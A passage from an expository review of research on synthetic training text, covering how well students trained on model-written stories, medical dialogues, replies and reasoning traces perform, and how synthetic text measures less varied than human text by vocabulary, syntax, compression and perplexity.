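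The student model had to pick a client's most urgent need from 18 possibilities. On real notes, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.438 after training on 1,895 synthetic notes made with the statistics and style examples, and 0.528 after training on 30,216 real notes. It reached only 0.267 after training on notes that GPT-5.2 wrote from a one-line scenario alone, but there were just 162 of these. With 162 notes of each synthetic kind, the scores were 0.295 with the statistics and style examples and 0.269 without them, so most of the gap between the two methods came from the number of notes.

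The synthetic histories also covered few real clients. Among clients with several notes, they came close to the histories of only 4.3% of real clients, while an equally small random sample of real clients came close to 18.6% of the others. The same local model labelled the real test notes and extracted the facts behind the synthetic ones, which may favour the synthetic data. However, the ratio of the two scores barely changed when checked against 250 labels by a human coder. The 9-point gap is harder to interpret because the student trained on synthetic notes had only a sixteenth as many examples.

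## How well text generators trained on synthetic text write

A text generator's output can't be checked against a single correct answer, as a classifier's can. If a story opens with a girl finding a box in the attic, thousands of continuations are acceptable, and hardly any share many words with the one a human author wrote. A word-by-word comparison with the human version would mark most good continuations as failures.

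Much of the difficulty is in scoring coherence, which is how well the parts of a text fit together in reference, causation and topic. Every sentence in a story can be grammatical and the story can still be incoherent, for example if a girl doesn't know what is in a box she packed a paragraph earlier.

### Judging coherence

Human readers are the natural standard for judging generated text, but their judgments depend on who they are. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, quickly notice when a reply ignores the question, but are less likely to notice a false statement in a confident, well-organised answer, because checking it takes time and often special knowledge. Experts catch more of these errors, but their time is expensive, so they usually read only a small sample.

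A language model can grade thousands of texts cheaply and give reasons for each grade. But if it shares the source model's writing habits, it may not flag stock phrases or implausibly tidy conversations.

The cheapest method is a formula. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, compute the "local coherence" of conversations between doctors and patients. A separate model turns each utterance into a list of numbers, $e_t$, in such a way that utterances with similar meanings get similar lists. For a conversation of $n$ utterances, local coherence is the average similarity between neighbours:

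$$\text{local coherence} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\cos(e_t, e_{t+1}).$$

The score drops when a conversation jumps between topics. But the formula compares only neighbouring utterances, so it cannot detect contradictions between distant ones, such as a patient saying at the start that their chest pain began last week and at the end that it began two years ago. Repetition also raises the score, because two nearly identical utterances have a similarity close to 1.

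### TinyStories

In 2023, small language models could rarely write a coherent paragraph. Those with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, tended to become incoherent after a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) suspected that part of the problem was the breadth of ordinary training text, because a model trained on Wikipedia has to learn an immense number of facts along with the language. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands.

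The main problem was that the source models wrote very similar stories, even at a high temperature. To vary them, Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 basic words. For each story, a program picked a verb, a noun and an adjective at random, and the source model had to use all three. The program also picked features such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. One story had to include the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", along with dialogue and a bad ending. In GPT-3.5's version, Lily decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm shakes the building and the roof falls on her decorations.

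To score the students, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings by hand, many of which broke off mid-sentence. Each student wrote ten continuations of every opening. GPT-4 first described the strengths and faults of each continuation, then marked it out of 10 for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. The students in the table all have eight layers, the successive stages in which a model processes text.

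| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 million | 6.14 | 4.68 | 4.45 |
| Student | 2.5 million | 7.23 | 5.97 | 7.10 |
| Student | 8.3 million | 7.72 | 6.54 | 8.02 |
| Student | 28 million | 8.34 | 6.85 | 8.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.43 | 4.30 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 8.75 | 8.21 | 9.93 |

The student with 8.3 million parameters scored well above GPT-2 large, a model more than ninety times its size. Between the smallest and largest students in the table, consistency rose by 4.5 points and grammar by only 2.2. The number of layers also mattered. A wide student with one layer scored 7.25 on consistency, while one of the same width with eight layers scored 9.34.

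In one opening, Alice has an apple and a carrot in her bag, gives the apple to Jack, then reaches into the bag again and takes something. To be consistent, the continuation should have her take the carrot. The smallest student continued with "it home" and the next smallest with "a big bite of the apple", but the student with 8.3 million parameters had her take out the carrot. That student still got some basic facts wrong. When a girl in another opening asked her mother whether cows can fly, it had the mother answer yes.

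Eldan and Li also checked whether the students were copying their training data. They compared word sequences in the students' stories with those in the training stories, and concluded that the students neither reproduced whole stories nor just changed the names in them. A student might also reuse the plot of a training story with new details. This is the most likely kind of copying, because the training data contains so many similar stories, but Eldan and Li considered it almost impossible to measure.

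The experiment does not measure a transfer gap, because Eldan and Li did not train a student on human-written children's stories for comparison. They wrote the test openings themselves but matched the style of the training stories, and GPT-4 had written some of the students' training data. The comparison with GPT-2 also favours the students, since GPT-2 was trained on all kinds of web pages and the students only on stories like those in the test. *TinyStories* still shows that a very small model can write coherently within one narrow kind of text, whatever makes such stories easy to learn.

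### SimpleStories

The random words in the TinyStories prompts varied what the stories were about but did not constrain how they began. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories, "there was a little" in 28% and "a little girl named" in 17%.

For their own dataset, Finke and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write about two million stories each in English and Japanese. Each prompt specified a topic, theme, style and narrative feature, and some also specified a grammatical construction or described an imagined author. To vary the openings, they also specified the part of speech and initial letter of each story's first word. The most common four-word phrase in the English stories, "took a deep breath", occurred in only 7.5% of them.

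The sentence patterns remained more uniform than the phrases. For each dataset, Finke and colleagues listed the hundred most common sequences of six parts of speech. At least one sequence from the dataset's own list appeared in every story in their TinyStories sample and in 89% of the stories in SimpleStories. GPT-4o-mini also had its own stock phrases, such as "felt a spark of", "felt a rush of" and "felt the weight of", each of which appeared in more than 3% of the stories.

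A GPT-based judge scored students trained on SimpleStories higher than a TinyStories student that Eldan and Li had released, with the biggest improvements in coherence and overall quality. But Finke and colleagues had also changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a model reads. They replaced GPT-2's, which has 50,257 possible pieces, with one that has 4,096. When they trained the same type of student on the same stories with each tokenizer, the new one raised coherence by 26.7 points out of 100 and quality by 27.5. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the tokenizer rather than from more varied stories. They also note that the sizes given for the TinyStories students leave out the parameters that represent the pieces of text, so the student listed at 33 million parameters has 68 million in total.

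### Medical conversations

The medical study by Li, Guo and colleagues is more demanding because it compares synthetic text with human text of the same kind. They recorded 256 conversations in a hospital cardiology department, in which doctors gathered information from patients with suspected coronary heart disease. From these they derived 5,120 patient profiles by varying the patients' ages, symptoms, moods and ways of speaking. The model Qwen3-32B then generated both sides of new conversations, using a profile for the patient and, for the doctor, a tree of questions based on clinical guidelines and the real conversations. Automatic checks flagged weak passages for rewriting, and the final dataset contained 9,714 conversations.

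Three experts and the language model DeepSeek-V2 each gave 50 real and 50 synthetic conversations scores out of 10 on four criteria: whether the speakers kept to their roles, the questions came in a proper order, the content was free of contradictions, and the text was clean. The table gives the range of average scores across these criteria and the local coherence of each dataset.

| Judge | Real conversations | Synthetic conversations |
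|---|---|---|
| Experts | 9.67–10 | 7.51–8.49 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 8.78–9.18 | 8.40–9.06 |
| Local coherence formula | 0.536 | 0.593 |

The experts rated the synthetic conversations up to two points lower than the real ones, while DeepSeek-V2 gave both kinds similar ratings. The formula gave higher scores to the synthetic conversations, perhaps because they were more regular. Nearly all of them had about 42 turns, while the real ones averaged 34 and varied much more in length.

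Li, Guo and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their system, and the results cast further doubt on the formula. When one model wrote the whole conversation instead of playing two separate roles, local coherence was 0.560, the highest of the six versions. But human graders gave these conversations only 7.70 for freedom from contradictions, compared with 9.17 for the full system. For the order of the questions, the graders gave them 6.28, while DeepSeek-V2 gave 8.84. The formula did give its lowest score to the version that the human graders also found least coherent.

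The exact size of the gap between real and synthetic conversations is uncertain. In this second comparison, the human graders gave the full system between 9.17 and 9.56, while the experts who also graded real conversations had given it no more than 8.49 on any criterion. People may grade synthetic text more strictly when they can compare it with real text. The study also reports strong agreement between the human and model grades, which is hard to reconcile with such different averages.

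Two of the three student models improved after training on the conversations, despite the flaws the experts found. Their task was to question a patient. The table shows how much of the key medical information each model obtained and how many of its questions were repeats.

| Student | Information obtained, before and after (%) | Repeated questions, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.5 → 46.8 | 79.6 → 19.3 |
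| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 29.3 → 44.7 | 30.6 → 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 36.2 → 23.2 | 27.5 → 66.6 |

A student model can evidently still learn which questions to ask from conversations that an expert finds unnatural. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that the training settings need to suit each model, but they do not explain why the third student got so much worse. They trained and tested the students on a mixture of real and synthetic conversations, and trained none on real conversations alone. The results therefore show that training on the data can be better than no training, but not how the data compares with human data.

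### Replies that models rarely write

People replying to a post on a website don't follow a set procedure, as a doctor does when taking a patient's history. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes about a month that the Stanford researchers Wu and Khatua spent trying to train a user simulator (a model that writes what a real user would write) on synthetic replies.

One example is a Reddit post asking whether social media and politics are ruining people's lives. The source model gave balanced advice when the prompt was simple. When a more elaborate prompt told it to behave like a human, it took a side, but gave much the same reasons each time. Many Reddit users mocked the post, while others responded emotionally or analysed why the site was becoming more political. Those who took a side also gave less predictable reasons than the model did. One disagreed with the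 post, saying that ignoring politics is a privilege many people do not have, and another agreed, saying that downvotes distort which opinions users see.

Wu and Khatua then trained two students by reinforcement learning, rewarding each reply according to how similar its meaning was to that of a reference reply. The reward rose steadily with 10,000 synthetic references but barely moved with about 10,000 human ones. A developer who saw only the synthetic result would have concluded that the simulator was learning to behave like a user.

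To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable the replies were to Qwen3-8B, a model that had not been trained on either dataset. GPT-4o-mini's replies were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own, while human replies were less predictable and varied much more. A student model can imitate synthetic replies easily because it already writes similarly.

This is good evidence that the synthetic replies covered a narrow range, but weaker evidence that human replies make better training data, because the student trained on human replies hardly improved either. People answer the same post in many ways, so similarity to a single reply is a poor target. Wu and Khatua also assumed without testing that the student trained on synthetic replies would do badly on human ones.

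### Imitating a stronger chatbot

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, several groups trained small open models on its answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations users had posted online.

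About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, the students did no better than before the imitation training, and sometimes worse. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

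| Training data | 7-billion student | 13-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-written questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The student models picked up ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, a model not trained on ChatGPT's answers also gave a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student trained on the most data and 83% for ChatGPT itself when it answered again. The proportion of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One student explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant knowledge could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs.

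Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, and that the much smaller amount of imitation data mainly changes how it expresses that knowledge. Using a larger base model improved the students far more than adding more imitation data did. Imitation worked much better when it targeted a single task. The result in the last row of the table comes from training on 6,000 examples that ChatGPT wrote after seeing a few real questions and answers.

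### Worked solutions in mathematics and code

Imitation of stronger models has since been very successful in mathematics and programming. The student now learns from reasoning traces, in which the source model writes out its working before it answers. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) dates the approach to Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student trained on GPT-4's explanations that did better than larger models. The approach spread widely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose traces users could read, and smaller models trained on those traces.

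*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 1.2 million solutions written by the open model QwQ-32B. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on 448,000 solutions from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In the table, AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The two studies used different LiveCodeBench problems, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

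| Study | Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 53.3 |
| Guha and colleagues | LiveCodeBench | 16.3 | 51.7 |
| Yan and colleagues | AIME 2025 | 47.4 | 83.3 |
| Yan and colleagues | LiveCodeBench | 35.1 | 67.5 |

These are real tests written by people, and whether an answer is correct is not a matter of taste. But neither study trained a comparable student on human-written solutions, so the figures are improvements over no training rather than transfer gaps. Guha and colleagues had the source model write new solutions even for questions that already had an answer.

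Training a student model on written reasoning can help it much more than training it on answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter student solved 0.8% of a set of primary-school word problems before training and 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone. When trained with reasoning traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, it solved between 52% and 55%. The traces added much less on a harder mathematics test, where questions and answers alone raised the score from 1.0% to 11.3% and traces raised it to between 12.1% and 16.3%.

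### Why checkable tasks transfer better

One explanation is that a program can filter out bad training examples for calculations and code, but not for stories or Reddit replies. It can compare a calculation's result with the known answer or run code on test cases. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes an early dataset, Bespoke-Stratos, whose makers filtered R1's solutions this way.

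However, filtering has mattered surprisingly little. Guha and colleagues compared several ways of selecting mathematics solutions, with 31,600 examples in each training set. Student models averaged 64.8 on mathematics tests when trained on randomly selected solutions and 61.4 when trained on solutions that a GPT model had selected for correctness. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* cites later results in which checking answers helped a student model with 32 billion parameters and hurt one with 7 billion. Yan and colleagues removed repetitive, badly structured and overlong solutions from their own dataset, but their filters did not check the answers.

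Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained some student models only on wrong solutions. They had a small model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 solutions with the right final answer and 25,778 with a wrong one. Students trained on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on the right ones, and kept 94.7% of the improvement over the untrained model. A solution with a wrong answer may be mostly sound apart from one arithmetic error.

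Correct reasoning in the training data still helps. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), student models trained on solutions whose reasoning people had checked did 5 to 8% better than those trained on the same number of solutions selected only for a correct final answer. But the people checking also rejected many solutions, and students trained on the larger, less strictly filtered set did better overall.

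Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn a way of working, such as dividing a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation, and apply it to knowledge they already have. In one experiment, training a student only on problems it had already solved in at least seven out of eight attempts still improved its scores on other tests. Variety in the problems also mattered little, since students did about equally well when trained on 128 attempts at each of 500 problems as on four attempts at each of 16,000.

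This conclusion also explains the earlier failure with ChatGPT. In both cases the student mostly learned the source model's style. A confident, orderly style does not help a student answer a factual question if it lacks the fact, but working step by step is a large part of doing mathematics. In stories and conversation, the source model's style is often what makes the text unlike human writing, so a student that learns the style well probably learns this fault too.

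The form of the reasoning in training data can make a large difference to how well a student model performs, even when the answers stay the same. *TraceForge* (2026) describes students trained on identical answers from GPT-6.1 Sol but with reasoning from two writers. On two programming tests, students trained on one writer's reasoning scored 3.7 and 6.6, while those trained on the other's scored 59.2 and 60.1. In Guha and colleagues' experiments, QwQ-32B was a better source of training data than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on several of the tests.

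The tests also account for some of the contrast. Mathematics tests are scored only on the final answer, so solving every problem in the same stilted style doesn't lower a student model's score, whereas in a user simulator that sameness is itself a failure. None of these studies compares the two directly by training one student on both kinds of task, with synthetic and human data for each.

Lack of variety in training data can be a problem for tasks with checkable answers as well as for open-ended writing. Yan and colleagues found that more varied solutions made better training data, as Ye and colleagues had found with film reviews. Raising the source model's temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the student model's score on AIME 2025 by 4.2 points, even though the solutions were harder for the student to learn.

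Students also struggle with long outputs. Yan and colleagues had a trained student answer 50,000 of its own training questions, and about 15,000 of its solutions were still unfinished at one and a half times the length of the source model's. In training, the student predicts each word from the source model's preceding text, but when it writes alone it must continue from its own, so small departures from what it saw in training can build up. The same can happen in a long story, which has no final answer to reveal the problem.

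## How synthetic text differs in structure from human text

Many of the students in the last section learned their source model's way of writing along with the task. Researchers can examine it directly in the text, before any student trains on it. They usually find a narrower range of vocabulary, syntax and discourse patterns (the ways sentences connect) than in human text of the same kind. This is called structural simplification, a slightly misleading name because the sentences are often longer and more complex than human ones.

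### Measuring variety

Two invented passages of 24 words each show what the common measures respond to.

Passage A: "The old man opened the door. The young girl closed the window. The small dog chased the cat. The tall boy kicked the ball."

Passage B: "Where was the dog? Not in the house. Not in the garden. Anna found the dog in the car, where she had left it."

The simplest measure of vocabulary variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Passage A has 17 different words, a ratio of 0.71, and passage B has 15, a ratio of 0.63. A is more varied by this measure. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it is only useful for comparing texts of similar length.

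For syntax, a program can sort sentences or phrases into types and measure how evenly the text uses them. Two indices from ecology, where they describe the mix of species in a habitat, do this. If $p_i$ is the share of type $i$, then

$$\text{Shannon: } H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \text{Simpson: } D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

All four sentences in passage A have the same pattern, so both indices are 0. Passage B has a question, two fragments without a verb and a complex sentence, with shares of ¼, ½ and ¼. Its Shannon index is 1.04 and its Simpson index is 0.625, which is the chance that two random draws from the passage give sentences of different types. Sentences average six words in both passages, so average length does not distinguish them.

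Compression detects repetition of any kind. A program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrences. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so a low ratio means the text is repetitive. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) first replace each word with its part of speech, so that the program finds repeated grammar instead of repeated words. Passage A becomes "determiner, adjective, noun, verb, determiner, noun" repeated four times, which compresses very well. Passage B repeats only the pattern of its two fragments.

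Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It equals $e^{-r}$, where $r$ is the average log-probability SuperGen used to rank its texts, so SuperGen in effect selected for low perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

### Two generations of models writing news

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, May 2026) compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with paragraphs written by two generations of language models. Each model received the headline and the first three words of the paragraph and wrote the rest. The older generation was six base models from 2023, including versions of LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral. A base model has only been pretrained, and it continues whatever text it is given. The newer generation was six models from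 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whose developers had also trained them to follow instructions.

The English Resource Grammar, a computer grammar that linguists have developed over decades, then analysed the sentences. It identifies each construction, such as an adjective before a noun, and gives each word a lexical type. A lexical type is a very narrow word class that records, for example, what kinds of phrase a verb needs after it.

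The journalists used the most varied constructions by both the Shannon and the Simpson index, and the newer models used the least varied. The 2023 models had the most varied lexical types, followed by the journalists and then the newer models. The journalists' scores hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

The newer models also wrote longer sentences that were easier to analyse. In the table, a token is a word or punctuation mark, and a short sentence has at most 15 tokens.

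| Writer | Tokens per sentence | Short sentences (%) | Fragments (%) | Sentences analysed successfully (%) | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists, 2023 | 22.3 | 33 | 13 | 93.4 | 11.5 |
| Base models of 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39 | 10–13 | 96.4–97.7 | 4.4–6.0 |
| Journalists, 2025 | 22.2 | 32 | 12 | 94.8 | 12.2 |
| Instruction-tuned models of 2024 | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4 | 2 | 97.9–98.5 | 4.6–9.5 |

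The older models' sentences took less time to parse mainly because they were shorter. At equal length, they took about as long as the journalists' sentences. The newer models' sentences took less time even at equal length. Those of 36 to 40 tokens took 17 to 25 seconds, compared with 30 for the journalists' sentences from 2025. The newer models evidently kept to common constructions that the grammar handles easily.

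Journalists used more proper names and more verbs that introduce a clause, such as "said", while the newer models used more adjectives, common nouns and plain transitive verbs. GPT-4o wrote very few quotations. Gude and colleagues suspect that training against false statements has made newer models avoid names, dates and other specifics, and that this changes their grammar as well as their content.

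The comparison does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the two generations of models also differ in size, training data and prompts. The base models continued the paragraph, while the newer models were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences. That instruction may account for some of the missing fragments.

An earlier study of the same base models, *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025), found a more mixed result for vocabulary. The journalists used roughly twice as many different dictionary entries as any single model, but an equally large sample from all six models together contained more entries than the journalists' text. In a comparison of twelve individual journalists and the models, the journalists differed more from each other in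 grammar than from a model, and the models differed very little from each other. A source model writes rather like an average journalist, so a dataset from one model lacks the differences between authors that a human dataset contains.

### Compression and text length

A text can have a rich vocabulary and still be highly regular, as passage A suggests. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found this on a large scale by comparing continuations of 466 to 489 words that people and six models had written from the same openings. People and models spread their word choices about equally evenly, but the models' texts compressed better. Texts by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had a comparatively high type-token ratio and were still more compressible than human texts, so the repetition was in how the models combined words.

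The difference grew with length. As Hadad and colleagues added one sentence at a time, the compression ratio of the human texts levelled off after about 20 sentences, while the ratio of the model texts kept falling. A regularity that is obvious over several pages may therefore not be visible in a short sample.

They found a similar pattern in 9,279 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose articles the model Grok has rewritten and expanded. Grokipedia's word choices were more evenly spread, yet its text was more compressible, most clearly at lengths of around 50 sentences. The gap narrowed in longer articles, probably because Grok mainly rewrites the beginning and leaves more of the human text unchanged further down.

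The difference in compressibility almost disappeared in short posts. On Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents, posts were slightly less compressible than human posts on Reddit over a limited range of lengths, and the two were close beyond about 25 sentences. Hadad and colleagues suggest that short posts leave little room for patterns to recur, and that prompts for casual conversation may also make the writing less regular. For a classifier of tweets or text messages, compressibility is therefore a poor guide to how well synthetic data matches human data.

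### Stories from pictures

Human stories can be less predictable than synthetic ones and still be more coherent. In *Humans vs Vision-Language Models*, Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared stories about the same 60 sequences of film images, written by people and by five models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL. Each story had one segment of text per image.

One of the five coherence measures is based on the people and things that a story mentions more than once. A program links the mentions of each one into a chain, then divides the average chain length by the number of chains. In passage B, the dog has three mentions ("the dog" twice and "it") and Anna has two, so the score is 2.5 divided by 2, or 1.25. Another function rescales this to between 0 and 1, giving 0.85. Passage A has no chains because every sentence introduces someone new.

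The other measures are how varied the logical links between segments are, how often the topic changes, how steadily the characters reappear, and how well the characters in the text match those in the images. The table shows the average scores and how many of the five models scored significantly below people.

| Measure | People | Models | Models significantly lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning to the same people and things | 0.77 | 0.58–0.73 | 4 |
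| Variety of links between segments | 0.46 | 0.35–0.43 | 3 |
| Changes of topic | 0.43 | 0.26–0.38 | 4 |
| Persistence of characters | 0.39 | 0.08–0.38 | 2 |
| Match with the characters in the images | 0.45 | 0.15–0.58 | 1 |
| Average of all five | 0.50 | 0.32–0.46 | 5 |

People connected events by cause more often than any of the models did, while most models mainly put events in chronological order. GPT-4o's text matched the images significantly better than people's did, as people were more willing to invent things the pictures did not show. *Coreference as an indicator of context scope in multimodal narrative*, an earlier study by the same group (Ilinykh, Lappin and colleagues), found that people also vary more in how they switch between references to different characters.

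Ilinykh and colleagues measured predictability by having three of the models compute the perplexity of every story. With Qwen3-VL, the human stories had an average perplexity of 13.6, while the averages for the models' stories ranged from 3.1 to 4.3. Human stories also had higher perplexity with the other two models, even though those stories had been published and may have been in the models' training data. Lappin (2026), who co-wrote the study, concludes in the review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that human narrative is both less predictable and more cohesive.

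The evidence that human stories are less predictable is stronger than the evidence that they are more cohesive. Two of the five measures, changes of topic and variety of links, give more varied stories higher scores, but a story that changes topic often is not obviously more coherent. The clearest evidence of cohesion is that people kept returning to the same characters and things. However, their stories averaged only 76 words, compared with 177 for the models, and longer stories have room for more chains, which lowers the score. When new writers received more detailed instructions and wrote 165 words on average, the human score on this measure dropped from 0.79 to 0.69, close to GPT-4o's 0.66. People still had the highest combined score, 0.48 against 0.38 to 0.46 for the models, and their stories remained far less predictable.

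### Conversations between children and adults

Synthetic conversations are the strongest evidence against equating simplification with simple sentences. TinyDialogues is a dataset of GPT-4-written conversations between adults and children aged 2, 5, 10 or 15, made for research on how models might learn language from the kind of speech children hear. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, October 2026) compares it with transcripts of real conversations: toddlers and older children with their caregivers, classroom lessons, and adults talking to each other.

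The synthetic data's vocabulary was close to that of real speech. Its type-token ratio was lower at the youngest ages, but the difference disappeared as the simulated child grew older. Part of the early difference may come from how transcribers spelled mispronounced words, such as "wadda" for "water".

GPT-4's synthetic conversations differed greatly from real ones in utterance length and grammar. Even with two-year-olds, the average utterance had 8.2 tokens, more than in the real classroom or adult data, because GPT-4 gave the caregivers very long turns. From age five, both speakers' utterances were far longer than anything in the real transcripts, and their sentences had deeper grammatical structure.

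Bunzeck and Padovani also sorted the utterances into nine types, including questions, commands, fragments and complex utterances with at least two predicates. The last column of the table gives the Shannon index calculated from their published shares of all nine types.

| Conversations | Fragments (%) | Complex utterances (%) | Shannon index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, toddlers | 46.0 | 8.9 | 1.77 |
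| Real, children over three | 39.3 | 14.4 | 1.86 |
| Real, classroom | 31.3 | 27.0 | 1.82 |
| Real, adults | 38.1 | 24.6 | 1.72 |
| Synthetic, age 2 | 30.0 | 51.3 | 1.32 |
| Synthetic, age 5 | 5.0 | 66.2 | 1.24 |
| Synthetic, age 10 | 2.1 | 75.2 | 0.92 |
| Synthetic, age 15 | 1.2 | 83.1 | 0.68 |

Real speakers of every age use a wide mixture of utterance types, and about a third or more of their utterances are fragments, such as "mm-hm" or a sentence broken off halfway. GPT-4 produced nearly every type, but complex utterances displaced the others, increasingly so as the simulated child got older. Grammatical errors also became rare in its output from age five, although the program that detected them was trained mainly on speech by children aged two to five and may be less reliable for older speakers.

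Neighbouring turns were more similar in meaning in the synthetic conversations than in real ones, with average scores of 0.38 to 0.49 compared with 0.22 to 0.30. The synthetic cardiology conversations in the last section also scored higher than real ones on almost the same formula, but experts rated them lower. Real speakers change the subject, mishear and interrupt, so a very high score can indicate unnatural dialogue.

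Bunzeck and Padovani think that GPT-4 drifts towards its usual style of complete written sentences as the simulated child gets older. To test a remedy, they built training examples from real transcripts. Each prompt gave the child's age, the participants, the number of turns and a summary written by a language model, and the target output was the original conversation. After training on roughly 5% of this data, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote 250 new conversations, in which 39.4% of utterances were fragments and 8.6% were complex. The diversity of the nine utterance types, measured by the Shannon index, was 1.85, as high as in the real data.

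In this pilot study, Bunzeck and Padovani report only this measure for the new conversations. They have not yet checked whether the conversations make sense, suit the child's age or work as training data. They had to raise the sampling temperature to 1.2 because at 0.8 some conversations were just a single word repeated.

### What simplification means

Structural simplification is best understood as less variety and more regularity. It can make sentences shorter, as in the base models' news paragraphs, or longer, as in the newer models' paragraphs and the conversations with children. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, show this clearly because they measured each feature's spread as well as its average. They gave Llama and Mistral models the beginnings of Wikipedia and news articles, or only the question titles from a forum for simple explanations, and compared the models'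 versions with the originals.

Average sentence length hardly changed. News sentences averaged 24.6 words in the originals and between 23.9 and 27.7 in the models' versions. The Llama versions of news and Wikipedia articles were more complex on average than the originals by most measures. But the models' texts varied less than the originals on all five measures, which included reading difficulty and the number of different grammatical relations in a sentence. The only clear exception was the depth of sentence structure in the forum answers. The models also produced fewer extreme cases, such as sentences with a clause as their subject ("That she left surprised everyone").

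*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) likewise reports that human texts are on average more syntactically diverse than texts from current model families. It also reports that human texts differ little from one another on this measure, so a varied mix of sentence types seems to be normal in human writing rather than limited to a few authors.

A synthetic dataset can match human text in readability scores and average sentence length while missing whole classes of sentence. A developer checking the dataset therefore needs to compare its distributions with those of human text, especially the rare cases. How much worse a student model performs without those cases is a separate question.

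### Why synthetic text is so uniform

Sampling is the most obvious cause. With the newer models, Gude and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, top-$k$ sampling and top-$p$ sampling, which keeps only the most likely words whose probabilities add up to $p$. Each setting makes unusual words less likely, and presumably also the unusual constructions that would have followed them.

Sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because Ju and colleagues still found less variety at a temperature of 1. Shaib and colleagues had OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, summarise film reviews at different sampling settings. They looked for templates, sequences of parts of speech that recur often in a model's output. With temperature and $p$ each set to 0.8 or 0.95, between 95.8% and 97.8% of the summaries contained a common six-word template. The settings made little difference within the range that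 developers normally use, though the study did not report higher temperatures.

Many researchers attribute the lack of variety to the training that follows pretraining. In instruction tuning, a model learns from examples of requests with good answers. In preference training, it then learns to favour the kinds of answers that people or another model rank higher. Both could narrow its output by rewarding a single good style. The fall in variety between the two generations of news-writing models fits this explanation. Gude and colleagues also cite experiments by Kirk and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human preferences reduced variety compared with instruction tuning alone.

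Instruction tuning does not explain other results. The 2023 base models had not been instruction-tuned, but their grammar was already less varied than the journalists'. In the compression study, the instruction-tuned Llama models were closer to human writers than their base versions were.

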